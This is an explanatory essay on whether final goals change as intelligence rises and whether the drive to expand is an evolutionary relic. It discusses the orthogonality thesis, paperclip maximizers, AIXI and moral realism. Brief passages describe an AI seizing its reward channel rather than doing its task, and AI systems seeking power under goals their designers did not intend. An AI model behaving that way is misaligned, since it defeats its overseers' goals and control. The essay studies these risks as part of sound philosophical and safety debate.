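# Do Final Goals Change as Intelligence Rises, and Is the Drive to Expand an Evolutionary Relic?

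## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Philosophers, AI researchers and astronomers disagree about whether an agent's final goals would change as it became more intelligent. One case they argue about is expansion, which means taking control of ever more space, matter and energy, at the extreme by settling other stars and galaxies. The answer bears on how advanced machines would behave and on why astronomers have found no trace of galaxy-spanning civilizations.

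One view is that living things spread because evolution gave them the urge to. Creatures that moved into new territory left more descendants than those that stayed put, and the descendants inherited the urge. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent being would recognize the urge as a leftover from its animal past and drop it. In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues for a version in which the motive lapses once a civilization's members are no longer biological. A popular version appears in Scientific American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale*, where a loud presence on the cosmic street "might betray the primitive mindset of recklessness".

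In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds instead that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Other critics set aside the urge to expand and argue that expansion is useful for most goals, or that those who expand end up outnumbering those who don't.

### Five premises

The view sounds like a single thought, but it needs five claims, and any of them could be false while the rest are true:

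1. Evolved beings want expansion for its own sake.
2. They want it because natural selection installed the want.
3. A sufficiently intelligent being would recognise this about itself.
4. Recognising it would remove the want.
5. Nothing else would then recommend expansion.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen makes an argument close to premises 1 and 2 in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that natural selection gave organisms an inner drive to survive, grow and reproduce, and that competition for resources added a drive to acquire as much as possible and keep it from others. Some space advocates go further. The National Space Society, an American group, describes humans as "innately a migratory species".

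A drive to acquire differs from a want for expansion, though. Selection mostly works through local stand-ins for reproductive success. In Heylighen's example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, and the animal needs no view about survival. Likewise, a leopard may want only enough territory to feed itself, but the species will still spread as the number of leopards grows. So a lineage can cover a continent without any of its members wanting it to, and premise 1 would be false of those members.

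The human evidence is disputed too. In *Myth-free space advocacy part I*, the philosopher James Schwartz (2017) points out that some cultures have not encouraged exploration, and that those that explored seldom did so for its own sake. He adds that the limited genetic evidence suggests selection favoured the genes associated with exploratory behaviour only after people had migrated, so those genes probably did not cause the migration.

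Premise 3 requires tracing particular wants to natural selection. That is harder than working out the general theory, which humans have already done. Discussing moral intuitions in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) calls claims of this specific kind extremely ambitious. A very intelligent being might still lack the historical record it would need to tell which of its wants came from selection and which came from upbringing or its own past decisions.

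Premise 4 is the step from knowing to no longer wanting. It is easy to overlook because other arguments reach a similar conclusion. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from studies of cities, in which output and energy use grow faster than population. If that pattern holds, demand approaches infinity in a finite time unless innovations reset the growth, and the resets have to come at ever shorter intervals. A civilization that sees where it is heading may turn to stability before it collapses, after which cosmic expansion is no longer a goal. They call this turn an "awakening", but it differs from premise 4 because the civilization is responding to a forecast rather than to the history of its wants. A civilization that cared above all about surviving could make the turn without changing its final goals.

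Premise 5 is needed because a being could lose its urge to spread and still have other uses for the stars.

### Intelligence, goals and drives

This report uses "intelligence" in Bostrom's sense of "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition leaves open which ends the reasoning serves. Some people use the word more widely, so that a being with foolish aims counts as unintelligent however well it pursues them. In that wider sense, intelligence improves goals almost by definition, and the substantive question is whether a being that becomes better at planning also comes to have wiser aims.

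An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach something else. A rough test is whether the agent would still want the thing if nothing further came of it. For example, most people would not want a train ticket to a city they had no wish to visit. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another, or both for the same agent. A person may play the piano for a living and also for love of it.

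An inherited drive is a motive an agent has because it helped the agent's ancestors survive and reproduce. The term describes where a motive came from, whereas "final" and "instrumental" describe the part a goal plays in the agent's reasoning now. Thirst is inherited, and a thirsty animal wants water without any further plan. But if an engineer built a machine whose final goal was to spread, that goal would not be an inherited drive, because the machine would have no ancestors.

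Stephen Omohundro used the word "drive" for the means that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue, whatever their goals. Bostrom objects in a footnote that the word suggests a felt pull, which willpower may sometimes resist. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, he notes, though filing one serves almost any goal a person in a modern society is likely to have. The same objection applies to talk of an "urge" to expand. A being might colonise a galaxy because doing so serves its goals, without feeling any urge that it could outgrow.

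### What "higher awareness" runs together

People who hold the view often say that the advanced being has a higher awareness. This can mean at least four things (intelligence, reflection, wisdom and consciousness), and the premises depend on them in different ways.

Reflection is an agent's examination of its own goals, including where they came from. It takes some intelligence, but a more intelligent agent does not necessarily reflect more, and a brilliant planner may never examine its own goals. Premise 3 requires an agent that can plan and also reflects.

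Wisdom is harder to define. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, treat it as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, for example because the values at stake can't be measured on one scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. Their examples include a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more of the patient's history. On this account, she is wise mostly because of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, which lets her recognize what she doesn't know.

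Johnson and colleagues also tabulate psychologists' theories of wisdom, several of which include moral content in the definition. Under one of them, a wise person must use knowledge for the common good. If "higher awareness" means wisdom in that sense, it follows from the definition that highly aware beings would not conquer their neighbours, and the open question is whether intelligence brings wisdom. Bostrom lists "renunciation of material acquisitiveness" among the values that people associate with wisdom, and denies that a superintelligence would have to share them.

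*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, follows Thomas Nagel in calling a system phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. It distinguishes this from access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, reflection and the control of action. It also says that metacognition can in principle occur without consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle. A system might solve hard problems without experiencing anything, and a human in drugged bliss experiences a great deal without solving any problems. They think the two are broadly correlated among animals, though, and suspect that this is not a coincidence.

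*Systems Explaining Systems* (2026) does not keep these terms apart. It describes consciousness as "the pinnacle of intelligence", the point at which a system understands the patterns underlying its own activity, which is close to what this report means by reflection. The wording matters for premise 4 because it makes it sound as though a being that understood itself must also have *felt* something, and that the feeling would change what it wanted. Both of those further claims need their own support.

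### One probe, three explanations

Suppose an agent builds a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that copies itself using material at its destination, and launches it toward another star. An observer sees the launch and wonders why it happened.

Perhaps the agent wants its kind to spread to other stars, and would launch the probe even if nothing else came of it. Expansion is then a final goal, and if the agent evolved, the drive to expand may be inherited.

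Spreading may serve some other goal. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still send probes to gather resources elsewhere, then use those resources to build defences for the planet and computers to work out better ways of running it.

Or perhaps the observer is looking at a survivor. Of many early agents, some launched probes and others stayed at home, and the launchers and their descendants now occupy most of the places where anyone might look. This is a selection effect, in which a trait becomes common because those who have it last or spread, whether or not anyone chose it. It doesn't determine the agent's own motive, so it is compatible with either of the other explanations.

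If the agent wants to spread as an end in itself, greater intelligence should make it better at planning and so give it faster, more reliable probes that use fewer resources. Nothing in the definition of intelligence implies that it would stop wanting to spread. Someone who accepts premise 4, however, expects it to stop launching probes once it understands where that want came from. We could test these predictions by seeing whether the agent keeps launching probes after it learns its own history, with the drawbacks and benefits of launching held fixed.

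If the probe is a means to something else, the decision to launch depends on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A better planner may see uses for distant matter that a worse one missed, and start launching probes without ever having felt an urge to. It may also find that its own star supplies everything it needs, and stop. Learning that its ancestors had a compulsion to colonize would not change either calculation.

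The selection effect applies to a population, so it can't be used to predict what a given agent will do as it grows more intelligent. Suppose 999 of 1,000 independent civilizations reflect on their origins and give up expansion. The remaining one keeps expanding, and in time its descendants hold most of the settled space. This happens only if the descendants resemble their parents in their willingness to expand and nobody else has closed off the space. Greater intelligence changes the outcome only if it changes practically every lineage or enables some lineages to restrain the others.

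A real launch could have all three causes at once. A species might have inherited a liking for new places, found a use for the metals there, and descended from the branch that left home. Premise 4 would then apply only to the inherited liking.

### Where a goal came from, and whether to keep it

Parental love has about as clear an evolutionary explanation as any human motive. Children carry their parents' genes, and parents who cared for their children left more surviving descendants. This explains why parents love their children, but spreading genes is not the aim of that love. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* that mothers love their children "for themselves, not for their genes", and that they also love children they have adopted. A parent who learns the evolutionary explanation learns something about her feelings, but it is not obvious that this gives her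 any reason to give them up.

The genetic fallacy is treating the cause of a view as an argument against it. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if that were true, a critic would still have to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave.

Kahane allows that a belief's origin sometimes affects whether it is justified. Someone who realises that they chose a belief by tossing a coin is no longer justified in holding it, because coin tosses have no connection with the truth. An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to values: people hold some evaluative belief because selection favoured it, and selection favours reproductive success whether or not the belief is true, so they are not justified in holding it. Such an argument shows at most that the belief is unjustified,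 not that it is false.

This applies to expansion only indirectly. If a being spreads because it believes that spreading is good, learning that selection would have given it that belief whether or not it was true may well undermine the belief. But if the being simply wants to spread, there is no truth claim to undermine. Premise 4 has a precedent in Nietzsche, whom Kahane quotes as holding that belief in God "falls away" once people see how it originated. Premise 4 requires the same to happen to a want.

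Selection shaped self-interest and the love of one's children as well as any urge to colonise, so anyone who rejects expansion because of its origin has to explain why the other two may stay. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, a 2017 paper that is sceptical of such debunking arguments, reports that some philosophers have used them against moral systems that recognise special duties, such as those parents think they have toward their own children. Kahane thinks that debunking arguments, if they work at all, would force people to radically revise their whole evaluative outlook.

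A defender of premise 4 could answer that expansion differs from parental love in some other way, perhaps because it harms others or conflicts with things the being cares about more. But then the harm or conflict is the reason to drop the urge to expand, whatever the urge's history. An evolutionary origin wouldn't justify expansion either. Schwartz argues against the idea that humans have an innate drive to migrate into space, and adds that even if they had one, it would be a fallacy to use it to justify spaceflight.

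## The orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence does not fix final goals

Premise 4 often rests on a broader idea, that great intelligence is incompatible with a crude goal. The standard opposing view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. The graph is only a rough picture, since goals have no natural order. One agent might be a superb planner and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Another might want to make as many paperclips as possible, and this paperclip maximizer has become the standard example in the debate.

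He thinks people misjudge such minds because they have only met human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are almost identical compared with the whole range of possible minds. If clever people tend to share certain tastes, it may be because they all have human brains.

Bostrom adds the caveat that a very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated motivations. An agent also doesn't have a goal unless the goal is integrated with the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A thermostat engraved with "promote world peace" doesn't have that goal, because the words don't affect when it switches the heating on or off. And a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. None of these caveats stops a highly intelligent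 being from wanting to expand, because that goal is simple enough to store and intelligence helps to achieve it.

A standard formula from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes the separation easy to see. An agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $U(o)$ measures how much the agent wants that outcome. A more intelligent agent has more accurate probabilities and considers more actions. The formula allows any $U$. If an engineer replaced a $U$ that counts settled stars with one that counts undisturbed stars, the agent could use the same predictions for the opposite purpose.

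### Beliefs, desires and Hume

One objection is that intelligence changes what an agent believes, and some beliefs may themselves motivate the agent. An agent intelligent enough to work out that conquering its neighbours is wrong might therefore stop wanting to.

Bostrom first answers with the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On this theory, people need a desire as well as a belief to act. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a being could learn every fact, including the facts about its own evolution, and those facts alone would not give it a new final goal.

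Philosophers dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could hold without it:

- Some beliefs might motivate an agent, but it could also have standing desires strong enough to override them. A being might feel some reluctance on judging that expansion is wrong, and go ahead because it wants the stars more.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could be excellent at prediction and planning and never form them.
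- Someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. A law connecting beliefs to motives would then have nothing to apply to.

Any one of these would be enough to defend a claim about what could exist, but they are less useful for predicting what an evolved civilization would do. Its members probably do have something like beliefs and desires, and their desire to expand might be weak enough for a moral belief to overcome. A critic who thinks that moral knowledge motivates could therefore accept that a ruthless superintelligence is possible and still expect most evolved beings not to be ruthless.

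### Intelligence without rationality

Bostrom writes about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers use "rational" to include good judgment about ends. His example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about pain and pleasure in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight headache next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He knows in advance what it will feel like and when it will happen.

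Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because he needs only the weaker claim that the man could still be intelligent. He could be a brilliant planner who schedules every painful appointment for a Tuesday. Similarly, filling the galaxy with copies of oneself might be irrational, but a being could still do it very competently.

Some people prefer a wider definition of "intelligence" that includes an agent's aims. Yudkowsky replies in *Orthogonality Thesis* that the choice of word makes no practical difference. An agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture most of a star's light, is no less powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a related objection, that a superintelligence would by definition also be better than humans at ethical reasoning. Häggström (2021) answers in *AI,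 orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that it could consider any ethical thought a human can and still choose according to the goal it already has.

Defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at reaching ends, makes it unsurprising that intelligence can serve many different ends. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the fullest defence of the thesis while a researcher at Oxford, concedes that some readers will find it too obvious to need defending. He says he defends it anyway because the belief that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally is surprisingly common.

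### Armstrong's argument, step by step

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals of crippling complexity, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

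The argument starts with AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Armstrong points out that this method works with any reward signal. Any measurable goal can be turned into such a signal by rewarding the agent only when the goal is met.

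AIXI maximizes a signal, which may stop matching what it is supposed to measure. If AIXI could seize control of the channel that reports new paperclips, it might do that and make none. Yudkowsky notes a similar limit in AIXI-tl, a version that a computer could in principle run. Its goals can depend only on direct functions of its sensory data, and it would be hard to adapt the design to have a goal about, say, the number of diamonds in the world. He doesn't count this against the thesis, which requires only that some design could have such a goal.

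AIXI also needs infinite computing power, so Armstrong moves to agents that could physically exist. Suppose an AIXI-like super-agent has some goal G and tries to design a real-world machine that will pursue G as effectively as possible. If it succeeds, the design is an example of a highly intelligent agent with goal G. The designer can be imaginary, because a design that would work is physically possible whether or not anyone finds it.

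However, the best possible machine for pursuing G might still be a poor one, if something about G prevents an efficient agent from having it. Armstrong replies by listing what anyone who believes in such a G must also believe. They must believe that no efficient real-world algorithm could have the goal, and that a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient agent with it would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI. They must also believe that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent, and that even a rich society strongly motivated to achieve G could not do so, since the society as a whole would count as an efficient agent with goal G.

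These claims are very hard to believe when the goal is expansion. They would mean that no society could competently settle other stars for the sake of settling them, however much it wanted to. It is just as hard to believe that no society could competently stay at home because it wanted to.

A critic can accept that an intelligent agent with goal G could exist and still argue that the goal would be unstable, so the agent would sooner or later drift away from it. Premise 4 is an objection of this kind, since it is consistent with intelligent beings wanting to expand until they reflect on where the desire came from. Armstrong's basic thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, and he explicitly declines to show that the two can vary freely over time. The dispute about expansion is mostly about how a being changes.

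His discussion of what humans could build bears more directly on that dispute. For machines of roughly human ability, his simplest argument is that a machine could have any goal a person has had, because a digital copy of that person's brain would have it. Human goals already vary enormously, and he suggests ways to extend the range. For instance, a programmer could combine an agent whose overriding goal is to survive with a simple monitor that threatens to erase it unless it makes progress on G. People under threat also pursue goals they don't care about, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent.

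Armstrong considers two ways the thesis could fail for machines that far exceed humans. *Incompleteness* is the claim that no superintelligence built by humans could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* is the stronger claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. He thinks convergence very unlikely, because it requires that designers with a goal of their own always fail to stop the machine's goals from drifting away from it, even when they foresee the problem and do everything they can to prevent it. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be "before it started feeding the hungry". He admits that the argument is weaker against incompleteness.

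He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that does nothing but answer questions accurately. A human-level machine with goal G could use the Oracle to predict the result of each of its options and pick the one that best serves G, so the pair would pursue G with superhuman foresight. Anyone who thinks that a superintelligence could not have goal G must therefore also think that nobody could build an Oracle. This seems right about foresight, but the human-level machine would still have to generate good options, unless the Oracle could suggest them.

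Armstrong says his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that humans could build, although he thinks they make it more likely. They do achieve the more modest aim he describes in an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, which is to make people argue for their expectation that a clever enough AI will discover the right morality, instead of treating it as the default.

### Possible, workable and likely

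People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

1. **Possibility.** For almost any final goal, a highly intelligent mind with that goal could exist.
2. **No penalty.** Such a mind need not be any more complicated or less capable than a mind with a more familiar goal, provided that the goals are equally hard to achieve.
3. **No correlation.** Among the minds that will actually exist, how intelligent a mind is tells an observer nothing about what it wants.

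Two things can be correlated even when every combination of them is possible. For example, anyone can set any four-digit bank card PIN with equal effort, but cautious people tend to avoid their own birthdays, so PINs are correlated with caution.

Like most of the arguments so far, the argument from the number of possible minds supports only a claim about possibility. Yudkowsky considers the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ minds that a million bits could describe. A claim that at least one of them has a certain property has that many chances to be true, which is a good reason to distrust claims about what every possible mind must do. But as he admits, the argument is not specific to goals. It equally supports the possibility of a mind that wants to settle the galaxy until it reads about evolution and then loses interest.

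Yudkowsky begins his case for the no-penalty claim by imagining rich aliens who offer to pay a million dollars for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to better factories. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning without being paid. *Orthogonality*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with tiny titanium cubes. For any mind that could calculate how to make cubes for payment, there could be another in which those calculations directly control its actions.

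This is a strong argument about planning, but it doesn't address how a lasting agent maintains its goal. The agent must notice when new knowledge makes the goal unclear and build successors that share it. Yudkowsky accepts that the no-penalty claim would be in doubt if these tasks turned out to be harder for some goals than for others. He reports that Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, considers something like this a significant possibility, though not the most likely outcome. On this hypothesis, only some goals would remain stable when a powerful but limited AI reflects on them, and human-friendly goals might not be among them.

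The no-penalty claim is compatible with some goals being easier to instil than others. *If Anyone Builds It* states that the orthogonality thesis has no bearing on how easy a goal is to instil, and that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to produce than others. Bostrom writes in a footnote that he is talking about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be difficult in practice.

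There is little evidence that intelligence and final goals are uncorrelated. The closest is Armstrong's list of famous scientists, whose politics and morals varied widely. Robert Oppenheimer was on the left and John von Neumann on the right, while Darwin was humane and Newton vindictive. These examples show that high intelligence doesn't force people into one moral outlook. But they are all human, and they can't rule out a moderate correlation, just as a few short basketball players don't show that height is irrelevant to basketball.

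Even if intelligence and final goals were completely uncorrelated, goals would not have to be randomly distributed. If every mind wanted to settle the stars, intelligence would be uncorrelated with that goal, but one could still confidently predict that a superintelligence would have it. So the large number of possible goals does not show that a superintelligence will probably want something alien without a further premise about how real minds acquire their goals.

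### The complaint that defenders switch claims

Critics complain that defenders of the thesis switch between two versions of it. When challenged, defenders claim only that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which almost everyone accepts. But then they argue that advanced AI will probably be dangerous as though they had shown that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. The name makes this easier, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

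*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) moves from a claim about what is possible to a prediction. It first gives the thesis as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. After a sentence on Hume, it concludes that an artificial general intelligence "will employ its intelligence to achieve its goals" and will not decide that they are pointless. Compatibility alone does not support this prediction, which also requires Hume's theory to be true of the machine. Even then, the machine's goals might change for some reason other than argument, such as damage or further training.

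*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay critical of the thesis, makes the same complaint about the paperclip maximizer. The essay accepts that the example illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values. It objects that people also use the example to suggest that a trivial goal would survive unlimited reflection and self-improvement, which the example doesn't establish.

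The complaint is fair to many uses of the thesis but less fair to its best-known statements. Bostrom concludes that nobody can "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, and the mere possibility that it won't is enough to support that conclusion. He goes further when he says that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate pi than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate claim about engineering. It is also hard to reconcile with the no-correlation reading, because if simple goals are easier to give to powerful machines, powerful machines will tend to have simple goals.

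Showing that something is possible can affect how confident people should be that it won't happen. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis as one premise in an argument about AI systems that nobody has yet deployed. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, people shouldn't be *extremely* confident that a new system won't, however intelligent it is. This is a sensible use of the thesis, which removes one reason for reassurance. Estimating the danger requires evidence about how developers train the system.

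The thesis is also ambiguous about environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, on which almost any goal is compatible with any intelligence level in *every* environment, from a weak one, on which they are compatible in *some* environment. The strong thesis is much easier to refute. If a powerful civilization destroyed every machine with the goal of making paperclips, an intelligent paperclip maximizer would have good reason to change its goal. Similarly, a galaxy with a strict police force might contain no expansionists, which would be consistent with the weak thesis.

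### Whether keeping goals separate costs too much

Real minds take shortcuts instead of working through the expected utility formula, because there are far too many outcomes to consider. Several critics argue that these shortcuts mix goals with intelligence.

*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) gives the computational version of this argument. In a fully separated design, a world model predicts the results of each action, a reward function ranks them, and a planner picks the best plan. An engineer could replace the reward function and leave the rest alone. But planning from scratch at every step takes a huge amount of computation. Many AI systems therefore learn a policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions, which moves the planning computation into training. A policy trained for one reward function may be useless for another.

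According to the essay, complete separation requires an agent to keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal in case some other goal ever needs it, like a driver who carries a map of everywhere so that she can work out any route. Memorising the way to the airport would get her there faster, but it wouldn't help her find the hospital. Practical designs, like human brains, give up some of this flexibility to save computation.

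Readers replied that the orthogonality thesis was only ever about which minds are possible. The LessWrong version of *orthogonality is expensive* accepts this and distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at runtime. Orthogonality in design means that someone could build an AI to pursue any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating, and only this kind is argued to be expensive. A machine designed from the start to make paperclips could use shortcuts specific to that task throughout, without the overhead of flexibility it doesn't use.

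If anything, the argument about lost performance counts against premise 4. An agent that had developed its skills for one goal would perform worse after giving it up, at least until it learned new skills. A species whose every institution had developed for settling new worlds might lose a lot by stopping. But a being might accept the loss if it no longer cared about the old goal.

Heylighen makes a more ambitious argument, based on the frame problem. An agent can't examine every consequence of every possible action, so it needs some way of telling what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences, and the real world has far more possibilities. Heylighen argues that an agent's values tell it what is relevant. Animals notice food and danger because those things matter to them, and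 evolution shaped their knowledge and their values together. He adds that large language models absorb both from human writing. He concludes that an agent obsessed with a single goal would get lost among endless possibilities, and that a flexible intelligence needs many values that limit one another.

Any capable agent needs a sense of relevance, as Heylighen says, but it doesn't follow that this sense must come from a broad set of humane values. Chess programs don't examine $10^{88}$ sequences either, and a program can learn which positions deserve attention by playing only to win. Heylighen would answer that chess is a small, closed world, but people often pursue one aim in the open world, as when they run a company for profit, and they use a great deal of general knowledge to do it. Even if intelligent agents do need many values, a taste for new territory could be one of them.

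Another difficulty is that $U$ assumes the agent can describe the outcomes it cares about, but greater intelligence may change the terms in which it describes the world. Suppose a people most want to please the spirit of their river, then learn enough to conclude that rivers have no spirits. They can't just pursue the same goal with better predictions. They may decide to protect the water, honour their ancestors' customs, or give up the goal entirely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues from such cases that goals and intelligence must be correlated, since agents state their goals in terms of their picture of the world, and intelligence changes that picture. Even a paperclip maximizer would have to redefine "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changed.

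This is a better objection than the one about cost because it applies to a single agent as it learns. It shows that some goals can't stay the same through every gain in understanding, but it doesn't show what they would become. The goal of "more space, matter and energy" seems more likely than most to survive. A new physics might change what counts as energy, but a being that wanted more of it could probably identify the new equivalent easily.

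### What the thesis permits about expansion

The possibility version contradicts the claim that a truly intelligent being must lose its appetite for territory, which is why Bostrom does not assume that a superintelligence will show "renunciation of material acquisitiveness". If it is true, a being could understand physics, history and its own origins far better than any human does and still want more stars.

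But the thesis equally permits a superintelligence with no wish to expand. A machine that only wants to count the sand on one island, or to write good string quartets, has no desire for other planets for their own sake. Another might want every star but its own left undisturbed. Goals like these are at least as easy to describe as a final goal of expansion. So the thesis also counts against the view that advanced beings must value expansion for its own sake.

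Most people who hold that expansion is an evolutionary relic could replace "must" with "nearly always" and keep most of their view. They can say that nearly all evolved beings who come to understand themselves will lose the urge to expand, just as nearly all children lose interest in their first toys. The possibility of exceptions doesn't refute this weaker claim. To refute it, a defender of orthogonality would need something like the no-correlation version, applied to evolved beings in particular, which the arguments from AIXI and the space of possible minds can't establish.

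Bostrom expects an intelligent alien to have motives typical of evolved creatures, perhaps concerning food, injury, reproduction or the protection of offspring. A machine, he says, need not care about any of these. Evolved minds are a small and unusual sample of possible minds, with similar histories and perhaps similar ways of changing their wants. If they do usually outgrow the urge to expand, the explanation must be something they share besides intelligence, such as a capacity to be moved by moral reasons or a conflict among their inherited drives.

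## The view that greater intelligence would revise final goals

Three separate arguments support the view that a more intelligent being would revise its final goals. One appeals to moral truth, another to the meaning of "intelligence", and the third to the evolutionary origin of values. Only the third is directly about expansion. The other two would count against expansion only if it turned out to be wrong.

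### The argument from moral truth

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argues in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* that a mind vastly smarter than John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It would then stop making paperclips. The full argument has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover them.
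3. Sincerely judging that an act is right gives a being some motive to do it.
4. That motive would be strong enough to override the being's other goals.

Philosophers call the claim about truth moral realism and the claim about motive motivational internalism. The argument needs both, as Häggström shows with the example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. The machine could work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. If moral realism is false, neither standard is correct, and the machine makes no mistake by ignoring both. If moral realism is true but internalism is false, the machine could know the correct standard and answer "Yes, but so what". Häggström calls the full set of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they are all true.

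Bentham's Bulldog defends the claim about discovery by comparing morality with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and that a bachelor can't be married. Nobody learns these truths by observation, so a mind that can grasp them could presumably grasp moral truths as well. The essay puts the probability of moral realism at about 85%, but still gives the orthogonality thesis a nearly 50% chance of being true, because the other steps in the argument are uncertain too.

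One weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that people who deny a theorem can usually be led into contradicting themselves, while Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays never contradicts himself. A commenter on the essay compares all possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent set of beliefs. On this view, reasoning moves a mind toward a centre near where it started, and nothing marks out the true one. Bentham's Bulldog replied that, besides making beliefs coherent, reasoning lets people grasp truths they had no inkling of before. This seems hard to test, since a mind that had settled on a coherent but false morality would also feel that it had grasped something deep.

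The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, argues from history instead. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks it would take some effort to produce one. At most, he accepts the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", the view that intelligence and goals are somewhat correlated. His main reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening people's empathy and helping to end slavery. He also describes the Second World War as "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis", and argues that the more moral side won partly because it attracted more intelligent people.

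The war is weak evidence that intelligence improves anyone's goals. The winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, and many of the scientists Aaronson lists were Jews with an obvious reason to oppose the Nazis. Their choice of side suggests instead that a country harms itself by persecuting scientists.

The point about education is better, but it has another explanation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* replied that knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and that most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. Someone who learns how slaves live may turn against slavery because she already cared about suffering, in which case her instrumental goals have changed but her final ones have not. Aaronson's prediction about machines also depends on the goals they already have. He thinks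 a superintelligence would not harvest the iron in human blood if one of its goals was "the pursuit and application of wisdom".

If this explanation is right, a paperclip maximizer is unlikely to reform, but evolved beings could still change a great deal. If they start out caring about others, as humans do, learning what their expansion does to its victims could turn them against it, whether or not moral realism is true.

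### Whether moral knowledge motivates

Motivational internalism is more controversial than moral realism. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, while 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism and 45% toward its denial, externalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of these specialists would accept or lean toward both realism and internalism. The true figure is probably lower, since moral realists are, as Dung notes, more likely than others to be externalists.

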